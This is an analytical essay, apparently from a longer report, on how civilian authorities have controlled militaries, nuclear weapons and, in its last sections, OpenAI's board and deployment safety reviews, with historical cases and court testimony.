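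By the next decade the ministry looked secure. A 2010 law gave the minister a joint staff and a larger role in choosing commanders. In *Civil–Military Relations in Brazil*, Bruneau and Tollefson (2014) judged that the military's prerogatives had fallen from high to moderate or low, and that civilian control was not in question at the time. They credited a wide range of institutions, many of which oversee the whole bureaucracy, not just the armed forces.

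Four years later, President Michel Temer put a general in charge of the ministry, which no law prevented. Under Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who became president in 2019, officers filled many more government posts. Littlefield and Block call the military's return to politics unexpected. They attribute its challenges to civilian authority both to conditions inside the military and to civilian threats to its privileges. Moving the commanders down one level in the hierarchy does not change those internal conditions.

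After losing the 2022 election, Bolsonaro explored ways to stay in power. The army and air force commanders testified that they had refused to support him. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup, along with several former officials, including the retired general who had been his defence minister. Brazil had created the post of defence minister to put civilians over the generals, but the general who held it joined the plot, which two serving commanders helped to stop. The commanders may have acted on principle or because they expected the coup to fail, and Kenwick's account would predict both motives.

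### Argentina's defence law

In Argentina, the army's behaviour changed while the law stayed the same. In April 1987, officers who wanted an end to trials for crimes under the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 seized an infantry school near Buenos Aires. President Raúl Alfonsín ordered the army to put down the revolt. General Ernesto Alais set out with a column of troops but moved so slowly that he never arrived. He did not refuse the order, so this is a clear case of shirking by delay. Alfonsín went to speak to the rebels himself, and they gave up. Two months later, Congress ended most prosecutions of lower-ranking officers.

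In April 1988, Argentina's Congress passed a defence law that confined the armed forces to threats from abroad and forbade military intelligence to work on domestic politics. Colonel Mohamed Alí Seineldín led the next rebellion that December. Loyal commanders were again slow to fight their comrades. The rebels surrendered after talks, but within weeks the army had a new chief and soldiers had a pay rise, both of which the rebels had wanted.

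Seineldín's followers rebelled once more in December 1990. This time loyal troops attacked, and the revolt was over in a day. The defence law was the same as in 1988, but President Carlos Menem had pardoned many officers in 1989, so most of the army no longer shared the rebels' main grievance. The rebels had also killed two loyal officers that morning. In Feaver's terms, *G* had fallen, because Menem was ordering senior officers to crush a revolt that many of them already wanted crushed for their own reasons.

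In 2006, 18 years after the law banned domestic spying by the military, an insider revealed that naval intelligence at a base in Patagonia was keeping files on politicians, journalists and activists. The defence minister, Nilda Garré, removed two admirals. That June, the government issued a decree setting out how the 1988 law would be applied, and Garré later gave civilians in her ministry more of the planning. The spying had continued despite the ban until someone inside the base exposed it, which is the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

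Civilians still hold these rights, but they can use them to bring officers back. In late 2025, Argentina's President Javier Milei chose the army's chief, General Carlos Presti, as defence minister, the first officer in the post since the dictatorship. An elected president can reverse that choice. The appointment will matter more in a dispute between the president and the army, when the minister's loyalties could be divided.

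### Goldwater-Nichols and the generals' own hierarchy

Yoo (2009) observes that one might expect the US president, as the constitutional commander in chief, to have more control over the military than over any other part of the executive branch. By the 1980s, the armed services were so independent of one another that they had trouble fighting together. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which mainly moved power among officers.

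Before the act, the heads of the services gave the president collective advice as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they often watered it down until every service could agree. The act made their chairman the president's principal military adviser and put the joint staff under him. The act also ran the chain of command from the president through the secretary of defense to the regional commanders, and it usually required officers to serve in a joint post before becoming generals or admirals. The service chiefs lost power to the chairman and the regional commanders.

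The act could strengthen or weaken civilian control. A president can act on one clear recommendation, while a compromise among four services may be meaningless. But rivalry between services is one of Feaver's fire alarms, because the air force has a reason to point out when the army exaggerates. The act lets the other chiefs submit their disagreements, although they first have to decide that a dispute with the chairman is worth it. *Civilian Control, Good Advice and Service Management* (Handy 2005) treats the act's effects on civilian control and on the quality of advice as separate questions, which makes sense because better advice can give the adviser more influence.

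General Colin Powell, who became chairman in 1989, made full use of the strengthened office. He opposed President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay men and women serve openly, and Clinton settled for a compromise. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) treats this as a clear case of insubordination and compares it with General Douglas MacArthur's defiance of President Truman during the Korean War. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Clinton left Powell in place. Powell was also a hero of the Gulf War, and Congress had strong objections to the plan, so we can't tell how much of his influence came from the act.

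A chairman has no such protection from a president willing to dismiss him. In February 2025, President Donald Trump removed General Charles Q. Brown well before the end of his term. Brown's successor, the retired general Dan Caine, had held none of the senior posts the law normally requires of a chairman, but the same law lets the president waive that requirement. Earlier presidents had both powers too, so the change in practice came from how Trump chose to use them.

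Disagreement between the president and Congress does not always give officers more freedom, although some accounts hold that it does because officers can play one off against the other. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this idea on three Air Force cases since the act. In 2013, the Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft and save an estimated $4.2 billion, and President Obama supported it. Congress prohibited the retirement and renewed its restrictions for eight years running. Congress prevailed because it controlled the money and did not need the president's agreement on the point.

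Harnly also explains why some orders leave more room for shirking than others. The A-10 law left little room because it was specific, immediate, lasting, and easy to enforce. When Congress created the Space Force in 2019, against the Air Force's wishes, it set few exact tasks and put many deadlines years away, so the Air Force could build the new service largely as it preferred. Similarly, an AI company's board leaves less room for shirking if it orders "do not offer this model to customers until the outside testers have signed" than if it orders "address the remaining concerns before wider deployment".

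Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, doubts that tighter supervision solves the problem. He points out that the American services' interests differ from those of their civilian superiors and from one another's, and he says more direct oversight has "a mixed track record at best". He explores making more use of competition instead, drawing on the economist Gordon Tullock's work on bureaucracy. If he is right, reforms that combine the services' views may take away some of the information that civilians need to supervise the services.

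### Had civilians already won?

In all three countries outside the United States, civilians were gaining strength before the law changed.

| Reform | What had already changed | Next open conflict | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2001 and 2003 | Talks on joining the EU came within reach, and by 2003 one party had a large majority | Presidential election, 2007 | The government, through the voters |
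| Brazil, 1999 | Elected presidents had governed for a decade | Air force commander's remarks, 1999 | The president, though the minister fell too |
| Argentina, 1988 | The army had lost the Falklands War, and courts had convicted former junta leaders | Rebellion, December 1988 | Neither side clearly |
| Argentina, 2006 | President Néstor Kirchner had retired much of the high command in 2003 | No comparable rebellion | No test |

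The order of events is especially clear in Turkey, where the generals lost an argument with the government and accepted the new law before parliament passed it. In June 2003, the secretary-general of the council, General Tuncer Kılınç, sent the government a letter warning against an earlier package of reforms. The government, which held 366 of parliament's 550 seats, submitted the package anyway, as CSIS recorded. A month later, the army signalled that it no longer objected to a civilian running the secretariat, according to RFE/RL (2003), and parliament passed the new law unanimously. Much of Turkish society supported joining the EU, so open resistance would have harmed the generals considerably.

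The laws may have done more than record what had already happened. A strong government may use a law to protect itself later, when it is weak. The evidence on whether this works in periods of weakness is mixed. Brazil formally kept its defence ministry through the Bolsonaro years, but the ministry did not restrain officers who had the president's support.

Argentina's civilian government was weak in December 2001, when the economy collapsed and rioting spread. President Fernando de la Rúa's government reportedly sounded out the army about restoring order, and senior officers answered that the law did not allow it unless Congress acted. De la Rúa resigned, Argentina had several presidents within two weeks, and the army stayed in its barracks. Officers who remembered the trials of the 1980s already had good reasons to stay out, but the law gave them a respectable way to refuse at a time when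 no civilian was strong enough to make them obey it.

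## What did control over nuclear weapons need besides legal authority?

The laws in Turkey, Brazil and Argentina specified whom officers had to obey, but the officers kept the weapons. American governments also tried to limit officers' physical ability to use nuclear weapons without permission. At different times they gave the bombs to a civilian agency, kept a vital part of each bomb on another continent, and fitted locks that opened only with a code. But they also signed orders that let commanders fire without asking first. Much of the record is now declassified, so we can compare the president's legal authority with what an officer standing next to a bomb could have done without him.

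The president's claim to decide dates from August 1945. Owens (2020) explains in *The President's Sole Authority* that Harry Truman had seen the order to bomb Japan but never explicitly authorised the attacks. When he learned that the military was preparing a third bomb, he forbade it to drop any more atomic bombs without his express authority.

### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when it orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off otherwise. Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem (Narang 2020). Precautions that serve one aim tend to hurt the other. If guards keep a vital part of a bomb in a separate building, a thief has to rob two buildings, but an enemy can disable the bomb by destroying either one.

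*Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992) contrasts *assertive* and *delegative control*. Under assertive control, civilians hold the means of using the weapons, so officers can't use them without civilian help. Under delegative control, officers hold the means, and civilians rely on them to follow orders. Delegative control favours "always", because officers can still use the weapons if the capital is destroyed. But it relies heavily on trust, since the threat of dismissal would do little to deter an officer who is about to start a nuclear war.

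### Who kept the bombs

From January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, a new agency run by five civilians, had custody of every American nuclear weapon. The president could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified study, describes the 20-year dispute that followed.

In April 1947, Truman had the sole right to order a nuclear attack, but nobody could have carried one out quickly. He was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team to assemble them.

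The military argued that it needed immediate access to the bombs and could not fight with weapons it had never handled. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the military could not rely on the bombs because it had no experience of storing or maintaining them. His argument was partly circular, since the military lacked that experience because the commission had the bombs. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the secretary of defense formally asked for the stockpile. Truman refused and called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

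Over the next two decades, he and his successors gave the military nearly everything it had asked for.

| Date | Change on paper | What a commander could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The military receives the non-nuclear parts of some bombs, partly for bases and ships overseas | Prepare a bomb, but not cause a nuclear explosion until a core arrives from the United States |
| 1951 | Truman sends the first nuclear cores to an Air Force unit on Guam | Complete a small number of bombs on the spot |
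| 1956 | Finished weapons still in civilian custody pass to the military automatically if a senior commander declares an emergency | Obtain those weapons without asking the president |
| 1959 | The military gets custody of all weapons at its bases and on its ships, including the most powerful ones | Keep complete weapons at hand in peacetime |
| 1967 | The commission gives up its last finished weapons | Almost nothing new |

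These steps changed how much help a commander would have needed to fire without permission, but none of them gave anyone permission to fire. The biggest change was probably the arrival of the cores. In 1950, even a rebellious officer in England could not have produced a nuclear explosion, because the cores were across the Atlantic.

Civilian custody inside the United States was a weak barrier to military seizure of the bombs. One commission member thought the commission's custody had become "an empty concept". By 1950, a storage depot called Site Baker had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, including roughly 200 who provided security. Soldiers also did the routine maintenance under civilian supervision. If their commander had decided to take the weapons, the 11 civilians could not have stopped him. The commission's scientists had also lost the advantage that Crozier's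 maintenance men had, because others had learned to do the scientists' work.

In 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower insisted that the civilian Atomic Energy Commission keep custody of bombs above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, even at military bases. Civilian custodians had to live on the bases and sail with the ships, which proved impractical. In 1956, the commission began naming the commanding officers as its custodians, so it kept formal custody but relied on the officers it was supposed to restrain.

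By 1959, the military held about 82% of the stockpile. Hardly anyone objected when the Atomic Energy Commission gave up its final share of about 6%, which saved 36 jobs and $293,000 a year. Missiles already had their warheads attached, and the time for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes, so a separate custodian would have delayed their use.

### Orders signed in advance

In 1956, Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. A broader authorisation followed in May 1957, and he approved detailed instructions in late 1959. The main condition, which Feaver and Geers quote in the title of *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, was that there was clearly no time for the president, or someone acting in his place, to decide. Another condition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated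 Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, was that an attack had made immediate communication with Washington impossible.

The president formally gave up no authority. He kept the right to decide, could make the instructions as narrow as he liked, and could take back command once the telephones worked again. But as Feaver and Geers point out, an officer with advance authority must have everything he needs to give a valid launch order, because he is supposed to act when nobody else can help him. The officer could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to the crews below him, and the safeguard was his honesty about whether the conditions for using his authority had been met.

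General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force's nuclear bombers, believed he already had the authority in practice to use nuclear weapons. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. By contrast, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* refers to an attack that "has in fact occurred" and that the commander has authenticated. LeMay may have been boasting, and no crisis tested his claim. But his crews had the aircraft and access to the bombs, so written conditions would have limited him only if he chose to follow them.

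There was a serious case for advance orders. If a Soviet strike killed the president, the legal line of succession ran through the vice president, the leaders of Congress and the cabinet, many of whom might be dead too, and few of whom knew the war plans. An alternative, letting command pass automatically to the next surviving official or officer, could have left several people each believing they were in charge whenever communications failed and came back. Advance orders avoided both problems and cost almost nothing. Feaver and Geers find the case strongest for air-defence missiles, which are useful only for minutes and would mostly have exploded over American and Canadian territory.

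Someone who writes an order in advance has to guess the circumstances in which it will be used. By 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. A commander who followed the plan could have destroyed a country that had attacked nobody. Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the response could be aimed at one country alone and a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear reply.

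The public learned most of this decades later. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, presented the first documents in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Burr (2001) published Eisenhower's instructions eight years after the archive first requested them. Parts are still secret. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and that the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of it in 1976. The public does not know whether any exists today. An outsider who relied on the published law during those years would have thought that only the president could order a nuclear strike.

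### A lock on the bomb

The coded locks came out of a dispute over whether the United States kept custody of nuclear weapons on allied aircraft. By 1960, other NATO countries had aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes, some carrying American nuclear bombs. American law did not allow other countries to possess these weapons, so an American guard stayed with each one. The Defense Department argued that the United States still had custody because getting past the guard would take an act of force. Chet Holifield, a senior congressman on the committee that oversaw atomic energy, was willing to accept this argument while the plane was on the ground, but not after it took off.

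After touring the bases, a subcommittee led by Holifield recommended that every weapon in NATO Europe have a *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President John F. Kennedy ordered these devices for weapons assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces were to use them. Officials' fears included an ally seizing a weapon and a "psychotic attempt" to fire one, according to records published by the National Security Archive.

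The order did not change Kennedy's legal authority. Before it, a pilot who overpowered the guard might have had a usable bomb, but once the locks were installed he would also have needed a code. The locks took time to reach the bases. The government gave the programme its highest priority in March 1963, but according to the Department of Defense's history, the president was still directing the department in June 1965 to install them "at the earliest practicable date".

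A lock enforces the requirement for presidential approval. The weapon stays disabled unless the president acts, so nobody has to decide whether to obey him. It also stays disabled if he is dead or unreachable, just as if he had refused. A government that wants locks but also wants to authorize a commander in advance must therefore give the commander the code, and the lock then restrains only the commander's subordinates.

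### Eight zeros

A lock adds little if the code is written down next to it, because anyone with the code has the means to fire. Bruce Blair was a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile (Jacobson, *Q&A*, 2018). According to him, this was roughly the situation with the Minuteman for years. In his column *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he claimed that the code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it.

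Commonplace Facts (2020) retells a story in which Strategic Air Command, which ran the Minuteman missiles, feared that locks would slow its response in an emergency, installed them when Kennedy insisted, and then set them all to zero. This story conflates two programmes, because Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO and the Minuteman missiles were in American silos. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* dates a government paper on a lock for Minuteman to August 1963.

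The Air Force denied Blair's claim, telling Congress in writing that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Under the 1973 edition, crews had to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 in normal conditions. Its launch checklist included a step for turning a switch that unlocked the missiles, but no step for entering a different code first. The March 1978 edition includes a step for inserting an unlock code.

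The denial could still be true in a narrow sense, if the zeros on the switches were not the signal that the missile received. But for the question of control, who had the code matters more than what its digits were. Blair quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a project to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it with the launch order instead. So by the command's own account, crews had previously had what they needed to unlock the missiles themselves.

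The documents support Blair well for the mid-1970s. His claims about the 1960s, and about why the command chose zeros, rest more on his own account. Even so, the crews were not entirely free to fire, because a rule required two people to be present and watch each other. Blair says that officers often broke this rule by sleeping on duty. When Strategic Air Command wanted to cut its crews to save money, it decided to let one officer sleep officially, and it needed a real lock because that officer would no longer be watching the other. If Blair is right, the president's control over the missiles improved in 1977 because the command wanted to spend less on crews.

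For years, the people with the highest authority over nuclear weapons may not have known what the locks on them did. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, writes that even presidents and defense secretaries were often unaware of the dangers in the arsenal.

### Warning and advice

A working lock keeps an officer from firing without the president, but it doesn't affect what the president decides. He can't watch for missiles himself, so officers operate the warning systems, tell him what they have detected, and present the options. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* argues that concentrating the power to launch in one person gives "enormous and irrevocable influence" to whoever supplies most of that person's information and criteria for deciding.

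Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack in a given year is one in 1,000, that the warning system would always detect it, and that a serious false alarm happens once every ten years. An alarm would then have only about a 1% chance of being real. The president needs someone to tell him whether it is real, and has only a few minutes to listen. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with so little time approves the agent's proposal without investigating. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) warns that the launch procedure can push a president into a hasty decision to retaliate, possibly after a false alarm. The lock would not prevent that launch, because the order would be genuine.

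Locks also provide less control once a war has begun. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards mainly cover the period before the president authorises any use. After a first limited strike, commanders need flexibility to respond to events, and the danger of an unauthorised launch rises just when the government most wants to keep the war small. Narang similarly doubts that countries fall neatly into assertive and delegative types. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority*, he argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whoever has the authority, and that states differ in when they do so.

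More time to decide would help a president more than better locks on the weapons. Under a policy of launching on warning, he has to decide before the first enemy warhead lands, so he can't wait to see whether the attack is real. William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, advised the government to cancel its plans for launching under attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the government disregarded his advice, and later presidents and officials kept questioning the policy.

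## Could OpenAI's nonprofit board control the company it governed?

The nonprofit board that governed OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 had broad legal authority over the company, but it had no technical means of enforcing that authority comparable to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The models ran on Microsoft's computers, and the engineers who built them could leave for another employer.

Much of the evidence about this period comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later left, against the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk made two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Witnesses testified under oath, but many had an interest in the outcome. Musk owned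 a competing AI company, and two of the most important witnesses against Altman, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, had left OpenAI to start their own AI companies. Messages written at the time are therefore better evidence than what people remembered in court.

### The board's powers and its limits

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that built and sold its models. The nonprofit's directors could set the company's policy and dismiss its chief executive, while Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on the leadership keeping the board informed.

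Microsoft's contracts gave it a strong position without a vote. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers on the 2023 agreement, under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. Microsoft received 49% of OpenAI's profits up to a cap and could place up to 20 of its employees inside the company. It also gained rights to everything OpenAI had developed or would develop during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that matches people across all subjects).

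By autumn 2023, the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were McCauley, the researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They had only half the votes, so they could not dismiss Altman without support from Brockman or Sutskever.

The directors had tried to add an AI safety expert, but Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because one of Quora's products used models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner said this did not meet the standard for conflicts of interest that the board had discussed. She thought Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. If she was right,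 the chief executive was trying to choose his own supervisors, which is how the co-opted boards that Coles and colleagues studied come about.

### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) meant to review models before deployment. It had no settled science to rely on. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

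In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had cleared it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

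Microsoft already had the model and the users, so it could start deployment without the DSB's help. The DSB could refuse clearance but had no way to keep the model offline during its review.

McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. She testified that his failure to disclose it was one reason for his dismissal. How much blame he deserves depends on what he knew at that meeting, which is unclear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time.

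Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety, testified that Microsoft's test itself posed little risk but set a bad precedent for more powerful models. Even a harmless launch can show who is able to ignore a review. Microsoft learned that it could go ahead without clearance, and it seems to have faced no consequences. The researcher Jacob Hilton told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

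### What Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo

The second incident concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, and did not involve Microsoft. Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether he was telling the truth. McCauley also listed this as a reason for the dismissal, separate from the Indian test.

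At least one press report applied the claim about the legal department to a launch in India. Merging the incidents suggests that Altman gave a false excuse for Microsoft's test, but McCauley did not describe that.

| | Test in India | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in Bing before DSB review | Altman wrongly told Murati that the model was exempt from DSB review, by her account |
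| Main evidence | The New Yorker's investigation and Microsoft's confirmation | Murati's testimony and screenshots |
| Still unclear | What Altman knew, and when | Whether the model went through review anyway |

Several people repeated the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, but they relied on the same source. McCauley said that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". Sutskever included the accusation in a memo to the outside directors, and in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he says that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question, and when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Murati could testify firsthand to what Altman told her, so the accusation has real support, but McCauley and Sutskever add little to it.

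Musk's lawyers went further and claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Answering on the assumption that this was true, David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert they had hired, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", but conceded that there had probably been times in his life when he had not told the truth.

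### How the directors learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without first telling the board. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was used to the board being poorly informed and was not surprised, but the episode led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

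OpenAI's board received nothing before ChatGPT launched, whereas the five directors in the hypothetical company received test results before their launch. The board could have ordered the company to withdraw ChatGPT afterwards, but within days that would have meant taking a very popular product away from its users.

McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to Altman's dismissal. Three concerned the DSB: the test in India, the statement about GPT-4 Turbo, and Altman's assurance that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The others were the ChatGPT release, the delay in adding a safety expert to the board, and Altman's claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave. Most of these complaints were about what the directors had been told, and a board that doubts its chief executive's reports is much less able to judge anything else he proposes.

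### Five days in November 2023

Toner testified that the dismissal began with Sutskever, who approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Isaac (2024) reported that Murati also took concerns to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. Sutskever then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever could vote on removing Altman, yet he thought the board could use its power only if it kept its plans secret.

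The board voted on Thursday, 16 November, according to automated-website.pages.dev's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a machine-written summary of a Verge article. Sutskever cast the fourth vote.

On Friday, the directors told Altman of their decision in a video call. According to Lopatto (2026), he testified that he was completely shocked and warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, but they said it was too late to stop it. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

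By Saturday, investors and senior staff were pressing for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Talks continued through Sunday, when the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

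On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. The eventual number was above 750, according to the automated summary. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

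Late on Tuesday, the fifth day, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, along with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

### The law firm and the jury

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the board for acting quickly, without making a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side.

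This finding can be reconciled with McCauley's list, since the directors could distrust what Altman told them about safety reviews without believing that any particular model was dangerous. But OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with the DSB incidents. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

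In May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The court therefore did not order Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership, which Musk had requested. The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict does not establish whether Altman misled Murati or his directors.

### Why the board gave way

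The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman and did so, but they could not make the dismissal last. They may have failed because they lacked leverage, did not explain their decision, or faced employees who refused to accept their authority.

The argument that the board lacked leverage begins with Microsoft's offer. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire most of OpenAI's staff, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. The lower figure averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though actual amounts must have varied enormously. Employees also had a more immediate reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

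If the directors had held firm and the staff had left, Microsoft would have had the people and broad rights to OpenAI's technology. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her position makes sense if destroying the company stops dangerous work, but with Microsoft ready to hire everyone, destroying OpenAI might only have moved the work to a company where the directors had no authority.

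Nobody had to carry out the threat to resign, so the number of signatures may exaggerate how many people would have left. Suppose 300 employees would leave whatever the others did, another 300 would leave if at least 250 others did, and the last 170 would leave only if at least 500 others did. All 770 would go, although 470 would have stayed if deciding alone. A public letter lets people in this position see how many others have signed. The directors had no comparable way to find out who would have stayed.

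The board's failure to explain its decision made it harder to win anyone over. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and said they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Most employees had read one sentence about Altman's candour and then heard from Lightcap that the decision had nothing to do with safety. A detailed account of the DSB incidents might have divided them.

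But a better explanation of the dismissal would probably not have changed Murati's mind, because she had supplied much of the evidence herself. She testified that Altman had been deceptive and was "creating chaos", yet she wanted him to remain chief executive because "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, gave the same reason for changing sides. He held about $4 billion in OpenAI shares but denied that he had worried about losing them.

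By signing the letter, employees also withheld the acceptance on which, in Barnard's view, authority depends. They might have followed almost any ordinary instruction from the board, but they would not accept this one. Some probably refused out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the directors had treated him, and others because they stood to lose a lot of money. We can't separate these motives, since nearly everyone had several. The refusal was so effective because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. If they had faced months without work, and the share sale had already paid out, fewer might have signed.

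The board's weak bargaining position is therefore the best of the three explanations. Unlike poor communication, it explains why Murati and Sutskever changed sides even though they knew the case against Altman as well as anyone. The secrecy and haste probably made the board's defeat faster and more complete.

In exchange for giving up their seats, the old directors got Altman and Brockman to come back without theirs and Altman to accept an investigation of his conduct. The choice of Taylor as chairman was more favourable to Altman. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the crisis, and the employees' letter had also suggested him. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial and recalled that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Altman got his board seat back in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

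## Does OpenAI's safety committee control which models are released?

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. Under the policy, an internal advisory group would study the results and recommend what to do, management would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. To block a launch, the board would have had to overrule chief executive Sam Altman weeks after the previous board had tried and failed to remove him.

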